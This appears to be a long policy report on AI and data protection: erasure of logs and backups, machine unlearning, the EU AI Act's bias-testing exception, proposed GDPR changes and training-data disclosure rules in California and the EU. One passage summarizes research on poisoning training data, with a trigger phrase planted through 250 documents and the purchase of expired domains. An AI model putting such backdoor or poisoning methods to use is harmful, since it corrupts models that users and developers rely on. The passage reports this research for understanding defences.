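An operator that deletes only the key for one action can calculate it again, because the software calculates each action's key from a key for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that erasure requires destroying or replacing the batch key. Destroying it also makes the other 99 actions unreadable unless the operator first encrypts them again under new keys. The software calculates the batch key from a master secret, so an operator that keeps that secret could also rebuild the batch key.

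Giving each applicant an independent random key would be simpler for a hiring system. A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 megabytes, and the employer can destroy one without affecting the rest.

The reported overhead is small. Recording an action took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 actions would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. In tests on mostly artificial data, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering. But the team timed five versions that added layers of protection against tampering, not encryption or erasure, so the overhead of erasing somebody's data is unknown.

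The hash that stays in the chain can also leak information. If the erased content was just "reject" and a score from 0 to 100, somebody could hash all 101 possibilities and find the right one. Adding a random value to the content before hashing, and encrypting the two together, would prevent this. The paper leaves open whether cryptographic erasure satisfies the GDPR, which it says depends partly on whether the remaining data, such as times and tool names, can be linked to a person.

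### Copies in logs and backups

Even a company that wants to erase everything may miss some copies. Sun and colleagues examined Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, and found that its delete command at first only marks a record as deleted. Copies may also survive in caches, logs, and snapshots (full backups). Elasticsearch has no command for removing one person's data from any of these places, and by default it sets no limit on how long event logs or snapshots are kept.

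The team wrote about 450 lines of code to remove the copies. On a 33-gigabyte collection, clearing the caches slowed the search engine to 50–60% of its normal speed for a few seconds. Restoring a backup snapshot took about 12 minutes, and so did creating a new one without the deleted record. That is manageable for one backup, but a company with a year of daily backups would need about six days of computing time for each round of deletions. Companies can reduce the work by handling requests in batches or letting old backups expire.

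A record of erasures can become a privacy problem too. In 2022 the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation whose logs contained too much information about people's erasure requests. A company needs some record to prove that it responded to a request, but not another copy of what it erased. The paper draws three rules from such cases: keep erased data out of the logs, record only what is essential, and set a date for deleting old logs. A company can follow all three and still meet the AI Act's minimum by setting a deletion date later than six months.

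### Personal data inside a trained model

If the employer had already used the woman's CV to train its next screening model, deleting the file would not necessarily remove what the model had learned from it. Whether she can demand more than the file's deletion depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The first is that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model. The second is that the model could reveal such data in its answers, whether or not the user is trying to obtain it. A model must meet this test even though it consists of numbers. The GDPR does not apply to a model that passes. If a model fails, the right to erasure may cover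 it as well as the files.

A company can completely remove the influence of one person's data by deleting it and training the model again, but doing this for every request is far too expensive for a large language model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed splitting the data into parts, training a small model on each, and combining their answers by vote. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model whose part contained it. With 20 parts, one request takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. But 20 requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 parts, so most of the saving disappears if requests arrive together. Splitting the data would also weaken a large language model, because much of what it learns depends on the quantity of data.

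Most research on language models therefore tries approximate unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to make it worse at reproducing the unwanted text while preserving its other abilities. These methods often remove less than they appear to. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that after unlearning, models trained to preserve their other abilities still had on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Rounding the models' internal numbers, which companies often do to make models cheaper to run, raised that share to 83%. Unlearning had changed many of the numbers so slightly that rounding reversed the change.

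The problem was still unsolved in 2026. Sun and colleagues write that there is no general or efficient way to make a model forget selected data. The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, obtained promises from ten large AI developers in October to improve how they handle personal data. It accepted that getting a person's details out of a trained model remained an open problem, according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

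Developers often use output filters instead, which check an answer before the user sees it and block certain names or details. A filter is cheap and works immediately, but it can block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Many people have that name, and a filter cannot easily distinguish between them. The developer also has to keep a list of blocked names, which means storing the names of people who asked for their data to be erased.

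Under the EDPB's test, a filter reduces the risk that a model reveals personal data in its answers, but not the risk that someone extracts the data from the model itself. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can run them without the filter.

It is better to keep personal data out of training from the start. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest excluding websites that typically contain certain kinds of data, filtering what remains, and replacing real data with artificial data where feasible. Developers should also label what they collect. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from online photographs, had not recorded who was in them, so it asked people who wanted their data erased to send a photograph. Sun and colleagues report that regulators imposed penalties of more than €40 million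 on the company, partly because of this practice.

### Destroying training data as a legal remedy

Regulators and courts can order deletion on a much larger scale. According to the EDPB's opinion, if a company has developed a model with unlawfully processed data, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model. In the United States, the FTC used a similar remedy in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company it accused of misleading users about face recognition, to delete the models it had developed from their photos.

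These remedies stop a company from profiting further from data it should not have had. They may also destroy the evidence of what the company did. To test whether a model has memorised a text, an auditor needs the text to compare with the model's answers. To find out why a model is biased or can explain how to make a poison, the auditor may need its training data.

In 2025 Anthropic settled with a group of authors for $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It also agreed to destroy the downloaded files, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. The settlement does not require it to destroy or retrain any model. Once the files are gone, no outsider can inspect the collection to check which books Anthropic used or how it selected them.

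Most of the books still exist, which limits the loss. An auditor who wants to test a Claude model for memorised novels can buy the novels. The settlement also lists the roughly half a million works it covers, but Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files. The list leaves out duplicates and books that did not meet conditions such as timely copyright registration, and it does not record which files went into which model.

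A company could preserve most of this information by recording each file's title, source and download date, the models trained on it, and a hash of its contents before destroying the files. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of seven million files would take up about 224 megabytes. An auditor with an identical copy of a file could later use the hash to confirm that it had been in the collection, but a different scan of the same book would not match. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years. This documentation describes the training data and its origin in less detail, and does not include the data itself.

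Such a record would be much less useful for personal data. An auditor cannot buy another copy of a deleted forum post or a rejected applicant's CV, so a hash would confirm only that some file had once existed. A court or regulator could keep a sealed copy for auditors, but the data would then still exist, and the person's erasure request would not have been met.

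## The European exception for testing AI with sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR generally bars companies from using the ethnicity data they need to test hiring software for discrimination. EU lawmakers wrote an exception for bias testing into the AI Act, and in July 2026 they extended it well beyond high-risk systems.

The ban doesn't affect every test for discrimination. Besides ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, the categories listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* include political opinions, trade union membership, genetic data, and fingerprints or face scans used to identify someone. Sex and age aren't listed, so a company can compare men with women, or older applicants with younger ones, under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

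### What a test misses without group labels

Suppose software screens 10,000 qualified applicants, of whom 9,000 belong to an ethnic majority and 1,000 to a minority. It wrongly rejects 10% of the majority (900 people) and 30% of the minority (300 people). A tester without ethnicity data sees only that the software wrongly rejected 1,200 people, or 12%, and can't tell from that figure whether it wrongly rejected 12% of each group.

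The tester could guess ethnicity from surnames. Say this method recognises only 600 of the 1,000 minority applicants and wrongly includes 450 people from the majority. The test result then depends on whether the software itself reacts to surnames.

| How the tester groups applicants | Wrongly rejected, minority | Wrongly rejected, majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By true ethnicity | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
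| By surname, if the software ignores surnames | 21.4% | 10.9% | 10.5 points |
| By surname, if the software rejects 40% of people with minority-sounding names | 40% | 8.7% | 31.3 points |

In the second row, the tester's mistakes mix the two groups and shrink the gap:

measured gap = true gap × (*a* + *b* − 1),

where *a* is the share of people labelled "minority" who really belong to it (600 of 1,050, or 57%) and *b* is the same share for the majority (8,550 of 8,950, or 96%). In the third row, the software penalises the names themselves, including those of the 450 majority applicants, so the surname test exaggerates the ethnic gap. The true error rates are the same in all three rows. To know which way the surname test errs, the tester needs the real ethnicity of at least some applicants.

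Guessing people's ethnicity probably doesn't avoid the ban either. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's top court held that Article 9 also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, and a column of guessed ethnicities is meant to reveal such facts.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The AI Act made the problem more acute for high-risk systems. *Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires their providers to look for biases in their data that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures to prevent and mitigate them. A provider might have been unable to meet this duty without using ethnicity data in breach of the GDPR.

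Article 10(5) of the original 2024 Act therefore let providers of high-risk systems use special category data for bias testing where this was strictly necessary, subject to a list of safeguards. Article 9 of the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data for a "substantial public interest", but only on the basis of an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects people's rights, and the AI Act served as that law.

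Article 10(5) did not cover an employer that bought hiring software and wanted to test it on its own applicants, or the developer of an ordinary chatbot. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change this as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. According to the summary on IPEX, a database of EU legislative documents, the proposal would let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use the exception. The Commission also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary".

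The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 by recommending that lawmakers keep strict necessity, define the scope clearly and require robust safeguards (National Law Review). Parliament and the member states reached agreement on 7 May (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). They accepted the wider scope but restored the stricter test, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

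The result was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July. It deletes Article 10(5) of the AI Act and inserts a new Article 4a. It also adds an exception for Article 4a to the clause under which the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. The only other article with such an exception concerns personal data in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under official supervision.

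### What Article 4a allows

Providers of high-risk systems may use special category data only as far as is strictly necessary to meet their duty to check for bias. The high-risk rules do not start until December 2027, but according to recital 9 of the regulation, the exception should apply earlier so that providers can prepare.

Everyone else who provides or deploys an AI system or model may use such data only to look for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Recital 9 gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits and licences. Article 4a specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. One such system would be hiring software that learns from its own past rejections, where an early bias could reinforce itself.

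All of them must meet six conditions, on top of the GDPR's other rules.

| Condition in Article 4a | What it could mean for the hiring test |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively | The company shows that invented CVs or surname guesses would misjudge the gap |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, with state-of-the-art security and pseudonymisation | The ethnicity file contains codes instead of names, and recruiters' software cannot read it |
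| (c) Strict, documented control of access, with duties of confidentiality | Two named analysts may open the file, and the system records each time they do |
| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access by them | The company does not send the file to an outside auditor |
| (e) Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The company deletes the labels after it has fixed the software and checked the fix |
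| (f) Written reasons why this use was strictly necessary | The company's GDPR records explain why it needed ethnicity data |

The word "strictly" may add little to the choice of method, because condition (a) already rules out sensitive data where something else would work. It probably matters more for how much sensitive data is used. In the example, a random sample of 2,000 applicants would include about 200 from the minority and would usually measure the 20-point gap to within 6.5 points. That is enough to show that the gap is real, so the company would struggle to justify recording the ethnicity of all 10,000.

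Condition (d) creates a problem for independent testing. An auditor could write the test, have the company run it and receive only the totals for each group, but would have to trust that the company used the right data. It's also unclear whether a cloud provider that stores the file on the company's instructions counts as another party. If it does, many smaller companies could not use the exception.

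The deletion duty also makes later testing harder. The bias may return in the next version of the software, and by then the company no longer has the labels and must collect them again. It can keep the group totals, but nobody can rerun the original test to check them. If the test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so the company can keep the labels until the end of a retention period it chooses itself.

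Article 4a also does not specify where a company should get the labels. Most employers do not know their applicants' ethnicity and would have to ask. People who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, and if they are missing from the sample, the measured gap may be wrong again.

### Was a new exception needed?

The European Union justifies the wider exception in Recital 9, which says that both the companies that build high-risk systems and those that use them can cause bias, and that bias also occurs in systems outside the high-risk category. For example, an employer that sets a higher cut-off score for its own vacancies can create a gap between ethnic groups that the developer never saw. Under Article 10(5), the employer had no right to use ethnicity data to look for it.

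The GDPR's existing exceptions already allowed some bias testing, but they left a real gap. A developer can pay 2,000 volunteers to submit CVs and state their ethnicity, with their explicit consent, and run the software on them. That works reasonably well before release but less well once the system is in use, because volunteers' CVs may differ from those of real applicants. Real applicants can't easily give valid consent to a company that is deciding whether to hire them, since they may worry that a refusal will count against them. National laws could also have authorised testing in the public interest, but a developer that sells across the EU would then have faced up to 27 sets of conditions.

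The exception could also invite abuse. "Bias detection" is a broad purpose, and Article 4a does not require a company to ask a regulator before it starts. A company could collect data on religion or health to check for bias, then use it for marketing or have it stolen. Conditions (b) to (e) forbid or limit most of this, but a regulator may discover a breach only when somebody complains or when it inspects the records required by condition (f). The data protection authorities' position seems about right. They did not ask lawmakers to abandon the exception, and strict necessity gives a regulator firmer grounds to object when a company collects too much.

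A company may also decide not to test, even though the exception removes the legal obstacle. Article 4a states that it creates no obligation for companies outside the high-risk rules, and companies have a reason to avoid testing because, if they discover a 20-point gap, they have produced evidence that rejected applicants could use in court.

### The unfinished changes to the GDPR

Article 4a comes from the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI. The other part, which is still a proposal, would amend the GDPR. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes Article 4a from two of the proposed GDPR changes that people easily confuse with it. One, which the Commission numbered Article 88c, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The other would add an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR for sensitive data that companies unintentionally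 include in AI training sets. Article 4a instead covers sensitive data that a company uses on purpose.

In February 2026 the data protection authorities saw no need for Article 88c, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, but wanted more clarity about the balancing of interests and the right to object if lawmakers kept it. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that special rules for one technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. By mid-April the member states had explicitly opposed the article, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. A later draft reduced it to a recital. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, from the law firm Noerr, describes this as a mistake because a full article would have reduced the legal uncertainty about training.

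The member states then reversed course and, on 21 October 2026, agreed a negotiating position that includes the article under a new number, 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would remain, and people could object whatever legal ground the company used. The new Article 9 exception would not allow companies to collect sensitive data deliberately. If they found any in their training data, they would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

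The Austrian privacy group noyb sees this as "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that using personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, even when the data is about people who have never been customers of an AI company. It also complains that the safeguards named in the article already apply under the GDPR. A month earlier, noyb's *KI* (2026) warned that companies would no longer need to weigh the interests in each case.

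noyb has a point about the safeguards, since the right to object exists already. Its claim about automatic lawfulness goes further than Cornelißen's account supports, because legitimate interest includes a balancing test. The more cautious criticism in EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) is more convincing. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that legitimate interest can be a proper ground when companies apply all three steps, but fears that courts and companies could read the Commission's version as a presumption that large-scale reuse is legal. A company that starts with such a presumption has less reason to do the balancing carefully.

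*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position. Germany's vote does not mean that it wanted stronger privacy rules, because *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported before the vote that Germany had pressed for looser ones, including a plan to exempt certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR.

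The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Its two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree on the basic aim. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, said she would accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants "a real deregulation agenda". The final text could therefore be quite different.

### Would the new wording cover misuse monitoring?

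The member states' phrase "development and operation" probably covers some safety work. Testing a model before release is part of developing it, and software that scans chats for dangerous requests is arguably part of operating it. But Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's original article as covering training, testing and validation. On that reading, safety tests would qualify, but monitoring users might not. Keeping a flagged chat for two years after closing the account is even harder to describe as operating the model.

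Even a broad reading of the exception would change little for most personal data. Companies can already rely on legitimate interest to monitor for misuse, and they would still have to pass the three-step test.

Special category data is a bigger problem because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, faith and sex lives, and legitimate interest does not lift the Article 9 ban on using such details. The proposed exception for unwanted sensitive data may not help. Under a May 2026 draft, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the exception would not have covered data collected through prompts when companies develop AI. If the final law keeps this limit, a company could not, for example, use the exception to build a misuse detector from real chats that mention users' health.

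The July regulation encourages misuse monitoring, but each company still has to work out how to do it while complying with privacy and data protection law. The regulation bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. Recital 12 lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards. It adds that providers could follow up and report misuse on services they control, such as a website, "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law".

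Lawmakers could write an exception for misuse monitoring on the model of Article 4a, with a named purpose, safeguards and a duty to delete. This would take time, since the AI Act's first draft contained the exception for high-risk systems in 2021 and the wider version took until 2026. They would also have to change the conditions. A bias test can use a sample of people and ends when the company has corrected the software, so the law can require deletion at that point. Misuse monitoring covers every user and never ends, so it would need fixed deletion dates. It can also lead to a ban or a police visit for a particular user, who should have a way to appeal. Condition (d), which keeps the data inside the company, would prevent the company from reporting a dangerous user to the police.

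## Publishing what a model was trained on

Article 4a lets companies test for bias with sensitive data only if the data stays inside the company. Two other laws require developers to publish a summary of what they trained their models on. California's has applied since January 2026, and the EU's has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Most large developers have published something, but little of it would help anyone check a model for safety. Copyright is part of the reason, because the owners of listed sources might sue.

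### What safety work can learn from training data

| Question | What it takes to answer it | What a short public summary adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data contain abusive images or instructions for weapons? | The files, or hashes to compare with known material | Something, if it names datasets that outsiders can download |
| Did a test's questions leak into training? | A search of the text for those questions | A latest collection date |
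| Did somebody plant poisoned pages? | The pages and where each came from | Almost nothing |
| Does the data include personal details? | The sources, and a search for a particular person | Whether the company used its customers' chats, for example |

Outsiders can look for abusive material in training data only if they can access the data. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images, and confirmed about 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had named LAION's data as their source, so its users knew the finding concerned them too. One line in a summary was useful in this case only because the dataset itself was public.

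A model trained on a test's answers can score well without having the ability the test measures. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for "some data", four weeks before the model's release on 3 September. Even if that date covers all the data, it rules out leaks only from tests that appeared in those four weeks.

Poisoned data is even harder to find. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute made models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase by planting 250 documents in each model's training data. A summary of the training data would not reveal 250 documents among billions. A detailed public list of sources could even help an attacker. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that $60 would have bought enough expired web addresses to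 control about 40,000 of the 400 million images (0.01%) in a public dataset.

Johnston complains in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that California's law requires developers to disclose when they first used their datasets, but not whether the datasets contain abusive images, information about biological weapons or benchmark questions. The EU requires companies to describe how they remove illegal content. A virology paper that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous is usually legal, so that requirement doesn't cover it.

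### What a list of sources can cost

Under US copyright law, the owner of a work registered in time can claim statutory damages instead of proving a loss. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. A company that infringed 100,000 works could therefore owe anything from

100,000 × $750 = $75 million

to

100,000 × $150,000 = $15 billion.

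Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 came to about $3,000 a book, which is four times the minimum statutory damages and 2% of the maximum. Earlier that year, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic's liability therefore depended on where it got the books, and a published summary of its training data that named Library Genesis would have given the authors much of the evidence they needed.

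Suppose a company has trained on a dataset of 100,000 registered books and would have to pay $3,000 for each, or $300 million, if the owners sued and won. If naming the dataset raises the chance of that from 20% to 50%, it adds 0.3 × $300 million = $90 million to the company's expected costs, while a vague description of the data adds nothing unless a regulator objects.

Plaintiffs have used developers' disclosures against them. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books, as part of the training data. Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and another author cited the paper when they sued Meta that July. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of the second paper before the lawsuit, so the suit can't explain the change, although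 Meta's lawyers may have expected one. In August, the website that hosted Books3 took it down after a Danish anti-piracy group complained. The removal protected the books' authors but left researchers without an easy way to check what Llama was trained on.

Academics at Stanford and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition had new questions and included companies that disclose less, so the fall overstates how much individual developers reduced their disclosure. A brief by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) quotes the index's finding that the area covering training data and computing power was the "least transparent".

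The index measures secrecy but doesn't explain it. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which grades the training-data summaries that EU law requires, provides more direct evidence. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that none of the summaries mentioned a data source that was then the subject of an AI training lawsuit. For example, Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries listed no scraped websites.

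### Copyright or trade secrets?

Companies that disclose little about their training data usually cite trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. They rarely cite fear of lawsuits. The two reasons overlap, since naming a dataset can help both a rival and a plaintiff, but some developers face mainly one of the two risks.

Bria AI sells image generators, so disclosure could help its competitors, but it trains on licensed pictures and has little to fear from copyright owners. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, trained its Apertus models largely on web pages that other people own, but it publishes its methods and has few trade secrets to protect. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table of grades from the AIAL lab, gives both an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta risk both copyright claims and the loss of trade secrets,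 and the lab gives their summaries a D+.

This suggests that neither risk alone is enough to stop a developer from disclosing its training data, though two examples are too few to prove it. Apertus also honours website owners' requests not to copy their pages, which lowers its copyright risk.

Developers withhold the proportions in which they mix books, code and web pages, which would greatly interest a competitor but be of little use to a plaintiff. They also withhold the names of ordinary websites, which matter mainly to plaintiffs because competitors can guess most of them. Some omissions seem to serve neither secrecy nor legal defense. Anthropic's California summary, as Johnston quotes it, puts the size of its datasets at "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Understating the size protects no secret and deters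 no plaintiff, so the most likely reason is carelessness, and Johnston thinks Claude wrote the document.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets online. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes a court order that lists twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected and first used it. The law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence.

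The law has no penalties of its own. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), enforcement would likely come through California's general law against unfair competition, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Nobody yet knows how a court would count violations for a summary that millions of people could read.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a brief summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets. xAI makes three arguments in the suit.

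1. **Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. According to xAI's motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the law "hands competitors a roadmap".
2. **Free speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them.
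3. **Vagueness.** The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of twelve topics is not exhaustive.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had made only general arguments about trade secrets. According to PPC Land, the company conceded that many AI developers use overlapping datasets, and it never alleged that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

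The outcome of the free speech claim depended on how strictly the court should test the law. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, so he applied the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980). Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win once both sides had produced evidence. He was less impressed by the vagueness argument, because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

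xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime, and developers must still publish their summaries.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed their brief in July with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summary to the list of ingredients on a food packet, and note that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing that it was a trade secret. This is rhetorically effective but doesn't settle much, because a company can be required to list its ingredients and still keep the recipe secret. The safety groups ask for a more lenient test, from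 *Zauderer* (1985), which covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a second brief that also argues for a relaxed standard.

Their brief is less convincing about what the law achieves. It gives the example of parents who want to know whether a developer trained a chatbot on datasets known to contain images of child abuse. Under AB 2013, they could find out only if the developer named its datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) examined the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic and expected other developers to copy their approach.

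### What OpenAI and Anthropic published in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs. The data comes from public sources, partners, users, human trainers and other AI models. It amounts to "trillions of tokens" and may include copyrighted works and personal information. OpenAI does not name any dataset, website or partner. It says it began collecting data around 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the 2021 date presumably applies only to systems recent enough to fall under the law.

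Anthropic's document is longer and addresses the topics one by one, but many of the answers are conditional. Anthropic writes that its datasets "may include" consumer information "to the extent such information is present" in its sources, which would be true of any developer's datasets. For the period of collection, it refers readers to each model's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Johnston didn't find the period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest model. He also found no mention of the pirated libraries or of the paper books that Anthropic bought and scanned. He still considers Anthropic's document possibly the best of the major developers' summaries.

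*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that if California accepts these vague summaries, xAI will struggle to show that compliance means giving up valuable secrets. But the same argument weakens the law, because the state can defend AB 2013 most easily by requiring little disclosure. If California rejected the summaries and demanded the names of datasets, xAI's claim would become much stronger, especially for models it developed before the legislature passed the law in 2024. A company that trained a model in 2023 could reasonably have expected to keep its sources secret.

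California could have avoided some of this conflict by including an exception for trade secrets in AB 2013. LawAI notes that the law has no such exception, while SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Unlike California, the EU supplies a form for this. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains what goes in each field, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra shows how a leading developer has filled it in.

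| Field | What the Commission asks for | What OpenAI answered |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands each for text, images, audio and video | The top band for all four |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of media | "Other", a box that OpenAI added |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known | Yes, but no names |
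| Websites crawled | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Its crawler GPTBot, dates, and categories of website |
| User data | Yes or no, and which services | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models, if on the market | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed specialised models |
| Other sources | A description | Material written by contractors and professionals |
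| Copyright opt-outs | How the provider respects them | GPTBot obeys website owners' machine-readable instructions |
| Illegal content | General measures for removing it | Measures that "may include" filters and hash-matching |

The Commission asks for the most detail about the data that is least secret. Anyone can download a public dataset, so providers must name the large ones. The parties to a licence already know about it, so providers need only say whether they have licensed any data. They don't have to disclose what share of the training data came from each source or list individual works, because the Act requires only a summary.

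The size bands reveal very little. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top band has no upper limit. Maynard compared the published summaries and found GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 in the same band as an open model with only three billion parameters.

The list of domains could reveal much more, even though it omits 90% of them. A company that had crawled 20 million domains would have to publish two million, enough for the owner of a newspaper or a large forum to find their site. An individual illustrator's website would probably be among the other 18 million, and so would a site set up to poison the training data. The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list, but this is voluntary.

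OpenAI replaced the list with phrases such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". Its answer on public datasets is also questionable. The Commission counts a dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. OpenAI used public datasets of images, audio and video but named none of them. That complies only if it used at least 34 of each type, since 33 datasets of 3% or less can't add up to 100%. OpenAI may have used that many, but it doesn't claim to have.

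OpenAI said in its California summary that it began collecting data around 2018, but its EU summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. It may have obtained older crawls from someone else. A regulator could resolve this with one question, which is a reason to have both summaries even when each gives little detail.

### Enforcement since August 2026

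For the first year, providers had to publish summaries, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not punish those that failed to. Many did very little, and Tech Policy Press reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any summaries in the required form. Providers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates of old ones to use this longer deadline.

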